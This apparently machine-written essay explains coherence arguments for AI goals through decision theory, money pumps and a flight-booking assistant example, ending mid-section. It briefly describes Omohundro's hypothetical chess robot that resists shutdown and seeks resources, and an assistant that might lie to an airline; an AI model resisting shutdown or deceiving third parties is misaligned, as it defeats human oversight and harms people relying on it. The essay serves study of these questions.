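# Coherent values and intelligence: whether a capable AI system needs one consistent set of goals

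## What it means for a system's values to be coherent

In decision theory, preferences are coherent when they fit together. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few simple rules acts as if pursuing a single quantity, which economists call utility. For decades the theory was mostly about what a rational person would choose and how far real people fall short. Since about 2007, researchers concerned about AI safety have used it to argue that a sufficiently capable AI system, however it was built, will come to act as if it had one consistent set of goals, because inconsistency leads to needless losses and capable systems avoid those. Other researchers think this claim is false, or that it is true but uninformative.

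### One assistant, three flights

Suppose a software assistant books travel, and the route in question has three flights a day.

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | £240 | 2 hours |
| One-stop | £150 | 5 hours |
| Overnight | £90 | 11 hours |

Saying that the assistant prefers the direct flight to the one-stop can mean two things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which explains the choice. Many economists take it to be only a disposition to choose. The economists' reading is easier to apply to software, because nobody has to settle whether a program judges anything. The philosopher Adam Bales adopts it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), where he aims to predict what AI systems do, not to ascribe mental states to them.

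Often the assistant cannot pick an outcome outright. A standby ticket might give the traveller a 70 per cent chance of the direct flight and a 30 per cent chance of the overnight one, at the fare for whichever it turns out to be. Decision theorists call any such set of outcomes, each with a probability, a lottery. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery too, with probability 1.)

Choices between lotteries show how strong the assistant's preferences are, as well as their order. Suppose the assistant ranks the direct flight first, the one-stop second and the overnight flight last. This ranking doesn't show whether the one-stop is nearly as good as the direct flight or barely better than the overnight one. To measure this, we can assign 0 to the overnight flight and 1 to the direct flight, then offer the assistant a choice between the one-stop for certain and a standby ticket, which gives it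 some chance of the direct flight and otherwise the overnight one. The assistant takes the standby ticket only if the chance of the direct flight is high enough. If it switches at 80 per cent, the one-stop gets 0.8. These numbers form a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the assistant prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. A standby ticket with a 70 per cent chance of the direct flight has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is below 0.8, so the assistant books the one-stop.

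The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the ends of the scale were 10 and 60, the one-stop flight would get 50 and every choice would be the same, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility a flight has in itself.

The function also does not have to exist anywhere in the code. An assistant that adds £50 to the fare for each hour of travel and picks the lowest expected total would behave exactly as described. Its totals are £340, £400 and £640, and £400 is four fifths of the way from the worst to the best. But an assistant with no hourly rate could make the same choices. The claim that AI will maximise expected utility can therefore mean that a system computes these quantities, or only that it acts as if it did. Bales uses the weaker claim, because the difference does not matter for prediction.

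Some preferences fit no utility function, even when they come from a rule that sounds sensible. An assistant might book the faster of two flights if their prices differ by less than £100, and the cheaper one otherwise. It would then prefer a direct flight to a one-stop that is £90 cheaper, the one-stop to an overnight flight that is £60 cheaper still, and the overnight flight to the direct one, because those two differ by £150. A utility function would have to score each flight higher than itself, which is impossible. No hourly value of time fits these choices either. Paying £90 to save three hours implies that an hour is worth at least £30, but declining to pay £150 to save nine hours implies that it is worth less than £17.

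Suppose the airline changes tickets for a £1 fee, plus or minus the difference in fare. The assistant starts with the overnight ticket, changes to the one-stop, then to the direct flight, then back to the overnight. Each change is acceptable under its rule, even with the fee included, but the traveller ends up with the original ticket and £3 less. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines a strategy as dominated if another is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The round trip is dominated by leaving the ticket alone. A series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off in this way is called a money pump, and an agent open to one is exploitable.

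An assistant can rank flights well without getting anybody to their destination. Suppose the airline cancels the direct flight at midnight. One assistant detects the cancellation, compares the remaining flights and rebooks. Another ranks flights just as faultlessly but does nothing until somebody asks. Only the first is goal-directed, meaning that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adjusts when circumstances change. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine gives the thermostat as an example of very little goal-directedness. If its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room it was meant to heat.

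Levine also observes that people who run such agents talk about them in terms of goals. After a mistaken booking, the operator wants to know what the agent was trying to do. People attribute goals because it helps them explain and predict behaviour, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that there is no established method for doing it reliably. A system that keeps missing a goal may have the goal but lack the skill, and one that keeps reaching it may be using it as a means to another goal. In their test, a language model had to move through a grid to a target square. When they left a key in the grid, with no door for it to open, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*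 (2025) defends the position that questions such as whether the key was one of the model's goals have no objective answer, and that any verdict only describes how well some formal model fits the system. That may be right about borderline cases like the key, but it gives little reason to doubt the difference between the two assistants at midnight.

### Three properties under one name

"Coherent" can refer to any of three properties. Preference coherence, the property in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, means that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, these axioms require that the agent rank any two lotteries, that the ranking contain no cycles, and that it respond to changes in probability in an orderly way. Behavioural consistency means acting towards the same ends across repeated runs, rewordings and long tasks. Integration of parts means that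 the components that shape what a system does agree, or have a settled way of resolving disagreement. The three properties tend to occur together in a well-organised person, but a software system can easily have one without the others.

The assistant with the £100 rule behaves consistently, but its preferences are circular. It gives the same three answers no matter how often it is asked or how the questions are worded, and anyone who knows the rule can predict them.

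The reverse case is an assistant that puts a fixed price on time within each session, but whose price depends on how the traveller words the request. With one phrasing, it values time at £50 an hour and chooses the direct flight. With another, it values time at £5 an hour and chooses the overnight flight, which totals £145 against £175 and £250 for the alternatives. Its preferences within a session never form a cycle. Across sessions, its choices serve no single goal, and a traveller who reopens the booking a few times will pay for that in fees. One could call this a single agent with unstable preferences or a succession of agents with stable ones. The choice is partly a matter of convention, but it has to be made, because coherence is a property of a particular set of preferences held over a particular period. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced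 AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives. The company will waste a great deal of effort, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside the core business the next, even if none of the three is trying to thwart the others.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro remarked in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. For example, a travel assistant might have two components running at the same time, one that minimises cost and one that minimises travel time, both able to change bookings. The cost component moves the traveller to the overnight flight, the time component moves the traveller back to the direct one, and the change fees add up even though each component's preferences are consistent.

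A rule for settling such disputes would integrate the parts, but it would not guarantee preference coherence. Bales makes the point with a company board that decides by majority vote, and it carries over to flights. Give the assistant three components:

- one ranks direct, one-stop, overnight;
- one ranks one-stop, overnight, direct;
- one ranks overnight, direct, one-stop.

Two of the three components prefer the direct flight to the one-stop, two prefer the one-stop to the overnight, and two prefer the overnight to the direct. The procedure is settled and each component is coherent, but the assistant's overall preferences form the same circle that the £100 rule produced. A lack of integration can also stay hidden. If the cheapest flight on a route is also the fastest, the budget and time components favour the same flight, and the assistant will look consistent until the timetable changes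 and the cheapest flight is no longer the fastest.

### What "intelligent" means

Omohundro's lecture defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition already partly answers the question of whether intelligence brings a consistent set of goals. Bales leaves the question open by counting a system as highly capable if it can carry out creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks about as well as people can. On this account, general intelligence need not be a single thing, and there may only be a set of distinct cognitive skills. Comparisons of capability may be vague when two systems are close, but they are clear enough when the systems are far apart, as with humans and chickens.

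"Intelligent" here means competent across many tasks, whether that competence comes from one overriding goal or from many components that barely agree. Researchers can measure something like this without deciding what a goal is. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the difficulty of the hardest tasks a system still completes about half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Levine reports that the horizon on a suite of software tasks had risen from seconds to about sixteen hours by May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months since 2019 and faster recently.

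### The argument from exploitation

Thornley traces the standard argument for coherence to Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Earlier theorists had begun with axioms that one had to accept to count as rational. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro says it is hard to argue that an AI system which evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular set of axioms. The much stronger argument, according to Omohundro, is that the system will suffer a loss if it does not. Omohundro called this loss a vulnerability, meaning something that uses up resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit from the system's own point of view. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving between the three, using up time and energy for no benefit.

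Many creatures live with vulnerabilities. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that nobody had yet exposed, and would have a reason to remove them. Omohundro (2008) extended this claim to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

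Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, broadened the argument. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Leaving aside projects too large for the remaining money, if the administrator's choices don't fit some consistent price per life, the same money could be moved around to save more people. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an earlier Arbital piece that Bales credits to Yudkowsky and dates to 2015, does not rely on self-improvement alone, since programmers would also prefer that their system not spend money on circular taxi rides, and training would tend to remove the habit. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real system, so the claim is only that a very capable system would look coherent to humans, because any inconsistency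 simple enough for them to predict in advance would also take little enough computation for the system to eliminate.

Bales put the argument into the form that is easiest to examine, as three premises. (Bales did so in order to criticise it.)

1. Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: highly capable AI will not be exploitable in this way.
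3. Informativeness: knowing that a system behaves as if maximising expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance together imply that highly capable AI will satisfy all the axioms. It then follows from a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function, that such AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. The case for Avoidance is that developers will put enormous effort into making systems competent, people will keep and improve the more capable systems, and AI will itself help with the work. Since exploitability makes systems less competent, these efforts should eliminate it. For example, if an assistant lost £3 whenever somebody led it round the three flights, its developers would soon add a rule to prevent this. The derivation doesn't use Informativeness, but without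 it the conclusion would be of little use.

The reasoning is still current. Levine repeats its core in September 2026, that competition may select against agents who pay to trade their way around a cycle, and adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so writes an objective into the process from the start. (Levine also warns that the trained system often does not end up pursuing that reward.)

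Whether the argument works matters a good deal. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while switched off, so it will resist being switched off. It will also try to get more machines and energy, because they could help it win more. He wrote that it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The flight assistant has a milder version of the same problem. If its utility function contains only price and hours, lying to the airline to get a cheaper seat carries no penalty. A system whose goals shift or conflict might not pursue any one of them so far.

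An incoherent system might not be easier to trust, however. If we know the utility function of a system that maximises expected utility, we can predict what it will do by working out which action has the highest expected utility. The booking assistant puts a different price on time depending on the wording, so a good booking on Monday doesn't guarantee a good one on Tuesday.

Researchers also have to decide what kind of system to prepare for. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a sceptical essay, argues that most safety work on strongly coherent agents will prove useless because powerful real-world systems will be of a different type. The Arbital piece presents the argument confidently, but it advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on the assumption that it will become coherent, unless they have other safeguards.

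## Utility functions as descriptions of preferences

The argument from exploitation uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to get from four axioms to a utility function. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about whether AI systems will satisfy the axioms and how much we learn from finding that some utility function fits a system's choices.

### The four axioms

The theorem concerns a finite list of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y can be outcomes or further lotteries. Only the overall probabilities matter, so a 50 per cent chance of a 70 per cent chance of the direct flight is the same as a 35 per cent chance of it. X ≽ Y means the agent regards X as at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y). If both hold, the agent is indifferent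 (X ~ Y).

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks any two lotteries, either one above the other or as equally good. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. | X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p above 0 |
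| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some p from 0 to 1 |

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the theorem in its modern form. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

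where EU(X) is the expected utility of X. Any two functions that do this for the same agent differ only in their scale and zero point.

Independence is easiest to see with a coin. Suppose the assistant prefers the direct flight to the one-stop, and the airline announces that it will toss a coin and send everybody by coach if it lands tails. The assistant should still prefer the ticket for the direct flight. On tails both tickets lead to the same coach, and on heads nothing has changed. (The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate this axiom without seeming irrational.)

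The axiom has to hold in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states only that if X is at least as good as Y, the mixture with X is at least as good as the mixture with Y. Without the converse, preferences can satisfy all four axioms even though no utility function represents them. Suppose an assistant is choosing between tickets that give different chances of a direct flight, with an overnight flight otherwise. It prefers a guaranteed seat on the direct flight and regards every other ticket as equally bad, whether the chance of the direct flight is 99 per cent or 1 per cent. Mixing can turn its preferences into indifference but never reverses them, so the one-way axiom holds, and so do the other three. But no utility function fits, because expected utility would have to rise with the chance of the direct flight.

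Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the very small chance of being killed by a car.

### Building the function

Suppose an assistant serves a traveller who minds stopovers more than the earlier one did. Let A be the direct flight, B the one-stop flight and C the overnight flight, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 as before. By continuity, there is a probability p such that a gamble giving A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. If p is 70 per cent, then u(B) = 0.7.

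Now offer the assistant two tickets. One gives a 40 per cent chance of A and the other a 50 per cent chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases. Their expected utilities are 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the assistant should take the first. It would have to do so even if nobody had ever told it about expected utility, because the preference follows from the axioms:

1. The assistant is indifferent between B and a 70 per cent chance of A. By independence, it is also indifferent if we put this lottery in the place of B in the second ticket. The second ticket is therefore exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of a 70 per cent chance of A, which is a 35 per cent chance of A.
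2. A 40 per cent chance of A is better than a 35 per cent chance. We can match the two lotteries so that they give the same flight in 95 per cent of cases (A in 35, C in 60). In the remaining 5 per cent, one gives A and the other gives C. Since the assistant prefers A to C, independence requires it to prefer the lottery with more of A.
3. By transitivity, the assistant prefers the first ticket to the second.

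The general proof works the same way. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from worst to best. If the agent is indifferent between the best and the worst, every outcome gets the same utility. Otherwise, by continuity, each outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and by independence only one probability of the best outcome makes this true. That probability is the outcome's utility. Independence also lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent lottery between the best and the worst. If the original lottery's outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … and utilities u₁, u₂, …, the chance of getting the best outcome is then p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, which is the lottery's expected utility. The agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

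Conversely, an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive because any two numbers can be compared and their order contains no cycles. Independence holds because mixing X and Y with the same Z shrinks the gap between their expected utilities by the factor p but can't change which is higher. Continuity holds because a weighted average of two numbers can take any value between them. So no single utility function can describe an agent who violates even one axiom, although a set of functions can sometimes describe an agent who leaves options unranked.

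The theorem applies even to a choice the agent faces only once. A separate argument for maximising expected utility is that the average result of many similar gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* objects that this argument is of little help with choices an agent makes once or a few times, such as a career. In the theorem, the average comes only from the way probabilities combine in a two-stage lottery.

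Maximising expected utility also differs from maximising expected money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but a pauper would be sensible to refuse to pay 9,000 for it, while a rich man would be sensible to buy it. The pauper's caution can be included in his utilities, for example 0 for nothing, 0.8 for 9,000 ducats and 1 for 20,000. Keeping the 9,000 then has a utility of 0.8, while the ticket has an expected utility of only 0.5.

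### What the numbers mean

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can end up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with free hands. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these outcomes utilities of 0, 5 and 10. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. Utilities of 2, 4 and 8 would rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Leaving it becomes the better choice because carrying the umbrella is now only a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway.

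The assistant's preferences between lotteries determine where B lies between C and A, and changing the scale or zero point doesn't alter that relative position. We can therefore say that the step from C to B is more than twice as large as the step from B to A (0.7 against 0.3), but we can't say how many times as good A is as B.

We also can't compare utilities between agents. Two travellers might both assign the one-stop flight a utility of 0.7, even if the overnight flight would make one miserable and only mildly annoy the other. Adding their utilities to decide who gets the last direct seat requires a way to convert between their scales, which the theorem doesn't provide. Adding the utilities of two components inside one assistant requires the same kind of conversion.

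### Getting probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but a real assistant has to decide without knowing the chance that fog will close the airport. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences alone.

Savage's framework contains states of the world (fog or no fog), outcomes (the traveller arrives on time or spends the night in a hotel) and acts, which assign an outcome to each state. We can find out which of two events an agent thinks is more likely by offering it a choice between winning a prize if the first happens and winning the same prize if the second does. An assistant that would rather win a £50 voucher if there is fog than if two coin tosses both land heads must consider fog more likely. Coin tosses also let us put numbers on these probabilities.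 If the assistant is indifferent between betting on any of the four possible results of two tosses, it gives each a probability of a quarter, so it gives fog a probability of more than a quarter. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, enough to measure the probability it gives fog to about one part in a thousand.

This method works only if the preferences are orderly, which Savage ensured with six axioms. Preferences must be complete and transitive. When two acts give the same outcome in some states, the agent must ignore those states in comparing them (Savage's sure-thing principle, which serves the same purpose as the independence axiom). The ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state occurs, and the size of the prize must not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. The other two axioms are technical conditions that the mathematics requires. The agent must not be indifferent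 to everything, and the states must be divisible as finely as the coin tosses divide them. If preferences satisfy all six, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from scale and zero point, such that the agent ranks every act f by the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over the states s.

The uniqueness of P depends on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. A bet on fog reveals only the product of the probability of fog and the value of the prize in fog. If a voucher could be worth twice as much in fog, someone who bets heavily on fog might think fog is likely, or might value vouchers more when stranded. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drop this assumption for software that learns a person's preferences from their choices.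 Their software learns a single function over acts without splitting it into beliefs and desires.

Savage also needed the agent to have preferences over some strange acts, because for every outcome there must be an act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes that if one outcome is total bliss for everyone, some act must bring it about even in states where a meteor wipes out the human race. In addition, the sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which state occurs. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to eighty" as a state, since quitting changes its probability. The smoker has to define the states by something quitting doesn't affect, such as how susceptible their body is to smoke.

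The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both difficulties by giving up the division into states, acts and outcomes. In his theory, the agent has beliefs and desires about propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. If a proposition X can come true in several ways X₁, X₂ and so on, its desirability, Des(X), is the sum of Des(Xᵢ) × P(Xᵢ given X). The value of booking the one-stop is the average value of the ways the journey might go, weighted by how likely each is if the assistant makes that booking. Because these probabilities depend on the act, the smoker's problem does not arise.

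The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem in 1966. It keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity and adds two conditions. The first, averaging, requires that if X and Y can't both be true, "X or Y" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. The second, impartiality, requires a test for whether two equally good propositions are also equally probable to give consistent results. Jeffrey acknowledged of impartiality, "The axiom is there because we need it".

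Bolker's theorem, unlike Savage's, doesn't generally give an agent a unique set of probabilities. Suppose an assistant thinks that a flight has a 40 per cent chance of being on time, with a value of 3, and a 60 per cent chance of being late, with a value of −2. We can describe the same preferences with a 70 per cent chance of being on time, still worth 3, and a 30 per cent chance of being late, now worth −7. Both descriptions give an average value of 0, and a suitable adjustment preserves the whole ranking however finely we divide the possibilities. The adjustment multiplies each proposition's probability by 1 + λU, where U is the proposition's value and λ is a small constant (here 0.25), and changes the values to match. The two descriptions differ even on whether the flight is more likely to be late or on time. Unless the agent's desires are unbounded, its preferences alone can't determine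 which probabilities are right. The philosopher James Joyce restored uniqueness by adding a separate ranking of which propositions the agent thinks more likely.

### Goals with absolute priority

Some people would like an AI system to have a goal that nothing can outweigh. Such a goal violates continuity but is compatible with the other three axioms. In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out how to represent preferences that satisfy those three axioms without continuity. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) states the result for a finite list of n outcomes. Preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by a list of at most n − 1 utility functions, applied in order. The agent compares expected values on the first function, turns to the second only if they tie, and so on. Such utilities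 are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction this kind of priority. Suppose the operator has told the booking assistant to stop when asked, and let D be the outcome in which it ignores the request. The first function assigns 0 to D and 1 to every other outcome. The second gives the flights their ordinary utilities. If one plan gets the traveller the direct flight with a one-in-a-million chance of D, and another gets the overnight flight with no chance of D, the assistant chooses the overnight flight, and would do so even if the chance of D were one in a trillion.

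The assistant's preferences violate continuity. The overnight flight ranks between the direct flight and D, so continuity requires some mixture of the direct flight and D to be exactly as good as the overnight flight. But any mixture with a chance of D is worse than the overnight flight, and the direct flight with no chance of D is better. Shakerinava and colleagues use this argument for any outcome so unsafe that no probability of it is acceptable. A single utility function can only approximate the policy. If D has a utility of −1,000,000, the overnight flight 0 and the direct flight 1, the assistant will accept the direct flight once the risk of D drops below about one in a million.

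Absolute priority is awkward in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that very many acts carry some chance of breaking an absolute ban on killing innocent people. Similarly, if every booking slightly changes the chance of D, the assistant will choose flights almost entirely by those differences, and price and duration will matter only when the risks are exactly equal. Bales shows that an agent of this kind will pay a penny to avoid a risk of 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or any smaller amount. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss. The obvious repair is to ignore small differences in risk, but doing this for each pair of options has the same structure as the rule that ignored price differences below £100, and it can produce the same kind of cycle.

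### Having a utility function and being describable by one

A utility function can describe an assistant's choices without existing anywhere in its code. In an extreme case, the assistant only looks up what to book in a table that a programmer has filled in for every situation. If the entries are consistent with each other, a utility function will describe them, even though the assistant never calculates a utility.

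Expected utility is only one way to describe an agent's preferences. Suppose one engineer gives the three flights utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and describes the assistant as maximising their average. Another gives them values of 2, 1.62 and 1, and describes the assistant as maximising a geometric mean, which raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. The second engineer's score is about 1.32 for the 40 per cent chance of the direct flight and about 1.27 for the 50 per cent chance of the one-stop. The second score is always 2 raised to the power of the first, so the two engineers will agree about every lottery, and no test of the assistant's choices could decide between their descriptions. The philosopher Lyle Zynda and others have made the same point about beliefs: an agent that fits the standard description also fits one in which its degrees of belief violate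 the laws of probability and it doesn't maximise expected utility.

One reply is that having a utility function just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms. This makes the inference from axioms to utilities trivial, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this reply still have to explain why the expected utility description is more useful than the alternatives. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems can neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. This dispute may not matter much for predicting choices, since both engineers make the same predictions, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to find the utility function inside a trained system and edit it.

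The theorem also doesn't establish that an agent ought to obey the axioms. It shows that a certain kind of description fits preferences if they satisfy the axioms, and doesn't fit them otherwise. Violating independence is not a mathematical error. Showing that it is irrational, or that a capable AI system wouldn't do it, requires a further premise about what is wrong with violating the axiom. The proof can't provide that premise because it doesn't involve trades, money or losses.

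## Whether inconsistent preferences lead to sure losses

The argument from exploitation works only if violating any one of the four axioms leads to a sure loss, since violating just one rules out a utility function. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, is the fullest attempt to show this. It offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something weaker for continuity. The pump for completeness is the most disputed, and the arguments for the other axioms partly depend on it.

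### A cycle of contracts

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also arrange an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate will give up $500 for one step up in rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C, but won't give up $1,000 for two steps, and so prefers C to A. The dean expects a $20 bribe for each change of contract.

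| Swap | Candidate's reason | Contract held | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | $0 |
| A for C | $1,000 more salary | C | $20 |
| C for B | Higher rank for $500 less | B | $40 |
| B for A | Higher rank for $500 less | A | $60 |

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

The dean relies on the candidate being willing to pay for a preferred contract. Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so some payment, perhaps a tiny one, is small enough to be worth making. The candidate could instead give up anything else they would rather keep.

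A cycle of strict preferences is an extreme violation of the transitivity axiom, but there are milder ones. Suppose a booking assistant treats two flights as equally fast if their durations differ by less than ten minutes. At equal fares, it is indifferent between a flight of 2 hours and one of 2 hours 8 minutes, and between that one and a flight of 2 hours 16 minutes, but it prefers the first to the third. These preferences violate transitivity, although they don't yet contain a strict cycle to exploit. Now suppose the middle flight costs 1p more than the slowest, and the fastest costs 1p more than the middle one. The assistant prefers the slowest to the middle one and the middle one to the fastest, because each is a penny cheaper and it ignores the eight-minute difference. It still prefers the fastest to the slowest, because saving sixteen minutes is worth more than 2p to it, so its preferences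 now form a strict cycle.

Gustafsson uses this trick to extend the money pump to all violations of transitivity. It works only if, whenever the agent prefers neither of two options, adding a penny to one makes the agent prefer it. This is true of options the agent regards as equally good, but it may be false of options the agent hasn't ranked. The argument for transitivity therefore assumes completeness, meaning that the agent has ranked every pair of options.

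### An agent that sees the trades coming

The candidate loses $60 by treating each offer as if it were the last. A candidate who knew about all three swaps in advance could reason backwards from the third, which they would accept. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave them with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave them with C and only $20 poorer. They prefer C, so they would refuse the second swap. They would still be happy to make the first, paying the dean one $20 bribe and getting C in return.

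Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the usual pump. He also thinks a pump should work on people who know what is coming, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't mean there is anything wrong with your preferences. His reply is a different series of offers, which he devised with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz:

1. The candidate can pay $20 to keep A, and the dean will make no more offers.
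2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, free of charge.
3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C, free of charge.

The candidate would take C at the third offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first offer is then a choice between ending up with A but $20 poorer and ending up with B. The candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, and so pays. Refusing all three offers would have left the candidate with A and the $20. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss, because the candidate works out what would happen later before deciding to pay.

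Gustafsson argues by contradiction, without assuming anything about how people choose after an error. This matters because the second and third offers arise only after a refusal that the argument calls irrational, and someone who has just made a mistake has little reason to expect to choose well next. Suppose a rational candidate could refuse the first two offers. The candidate would still be rational at the third offer and would take C, so refusing B was a mistake. A rational candidate who reached the second offer would therefore take B, but then refusing the first offer was a mistake too. If the preferences remain cyclic when a penny is added to each option, a longer version of the pump can extract more than $1,000,000.

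The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested a rule that would protect the candidate: where possible, avoid any path that might lead to a result you wouldn't have picked from the full list. The candidate would then refuse the first offer, because it might lead to A with $20 gone, and plain A is on the list. Gustafsson responds with a case in which the dean will draw one of the three contracts at random. The candidate can pay $20 beforehand to keep whichever contract is drawn. If the candidate doesn't pay, the dean will offer after the draw to swap the contract for the one the candidate prefers to it, for $40. The candidate would accept this swap whichever contract was drawn. So refusing to pay leads to an equal chance of each contract with $40 gone, while paying leads to the same chances with $20 gone. Since the candidate can't count on reaching a result they would have picked from the full list,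 the rule forbids neither path, and the candidate pays $20.

Another worry is that money-pump arguments would count even agents that maximise expected utility as irrational. Such an agent might face an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar to the last, and have to return everything and pay a fine if it accepts them all. Each offer looks worth taking. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require accepting every offer, because an agent with foresight would then expect the fine and refuse the first.

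Such set-ups are contrived, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that anyone is likely to face one. His principle is that preferences are irrational if they would force a sure loss in even one possible situation, however rare. The principle doesn't depend on whether real systems would ever face such trades.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Exploiting a violation of independence requires a different kind of money pump, with a chance event in the middle. Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* adapts two choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

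| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
| Second choice | 34 per cent chance of $24,000 | 33 per cent chance of $27,000 |

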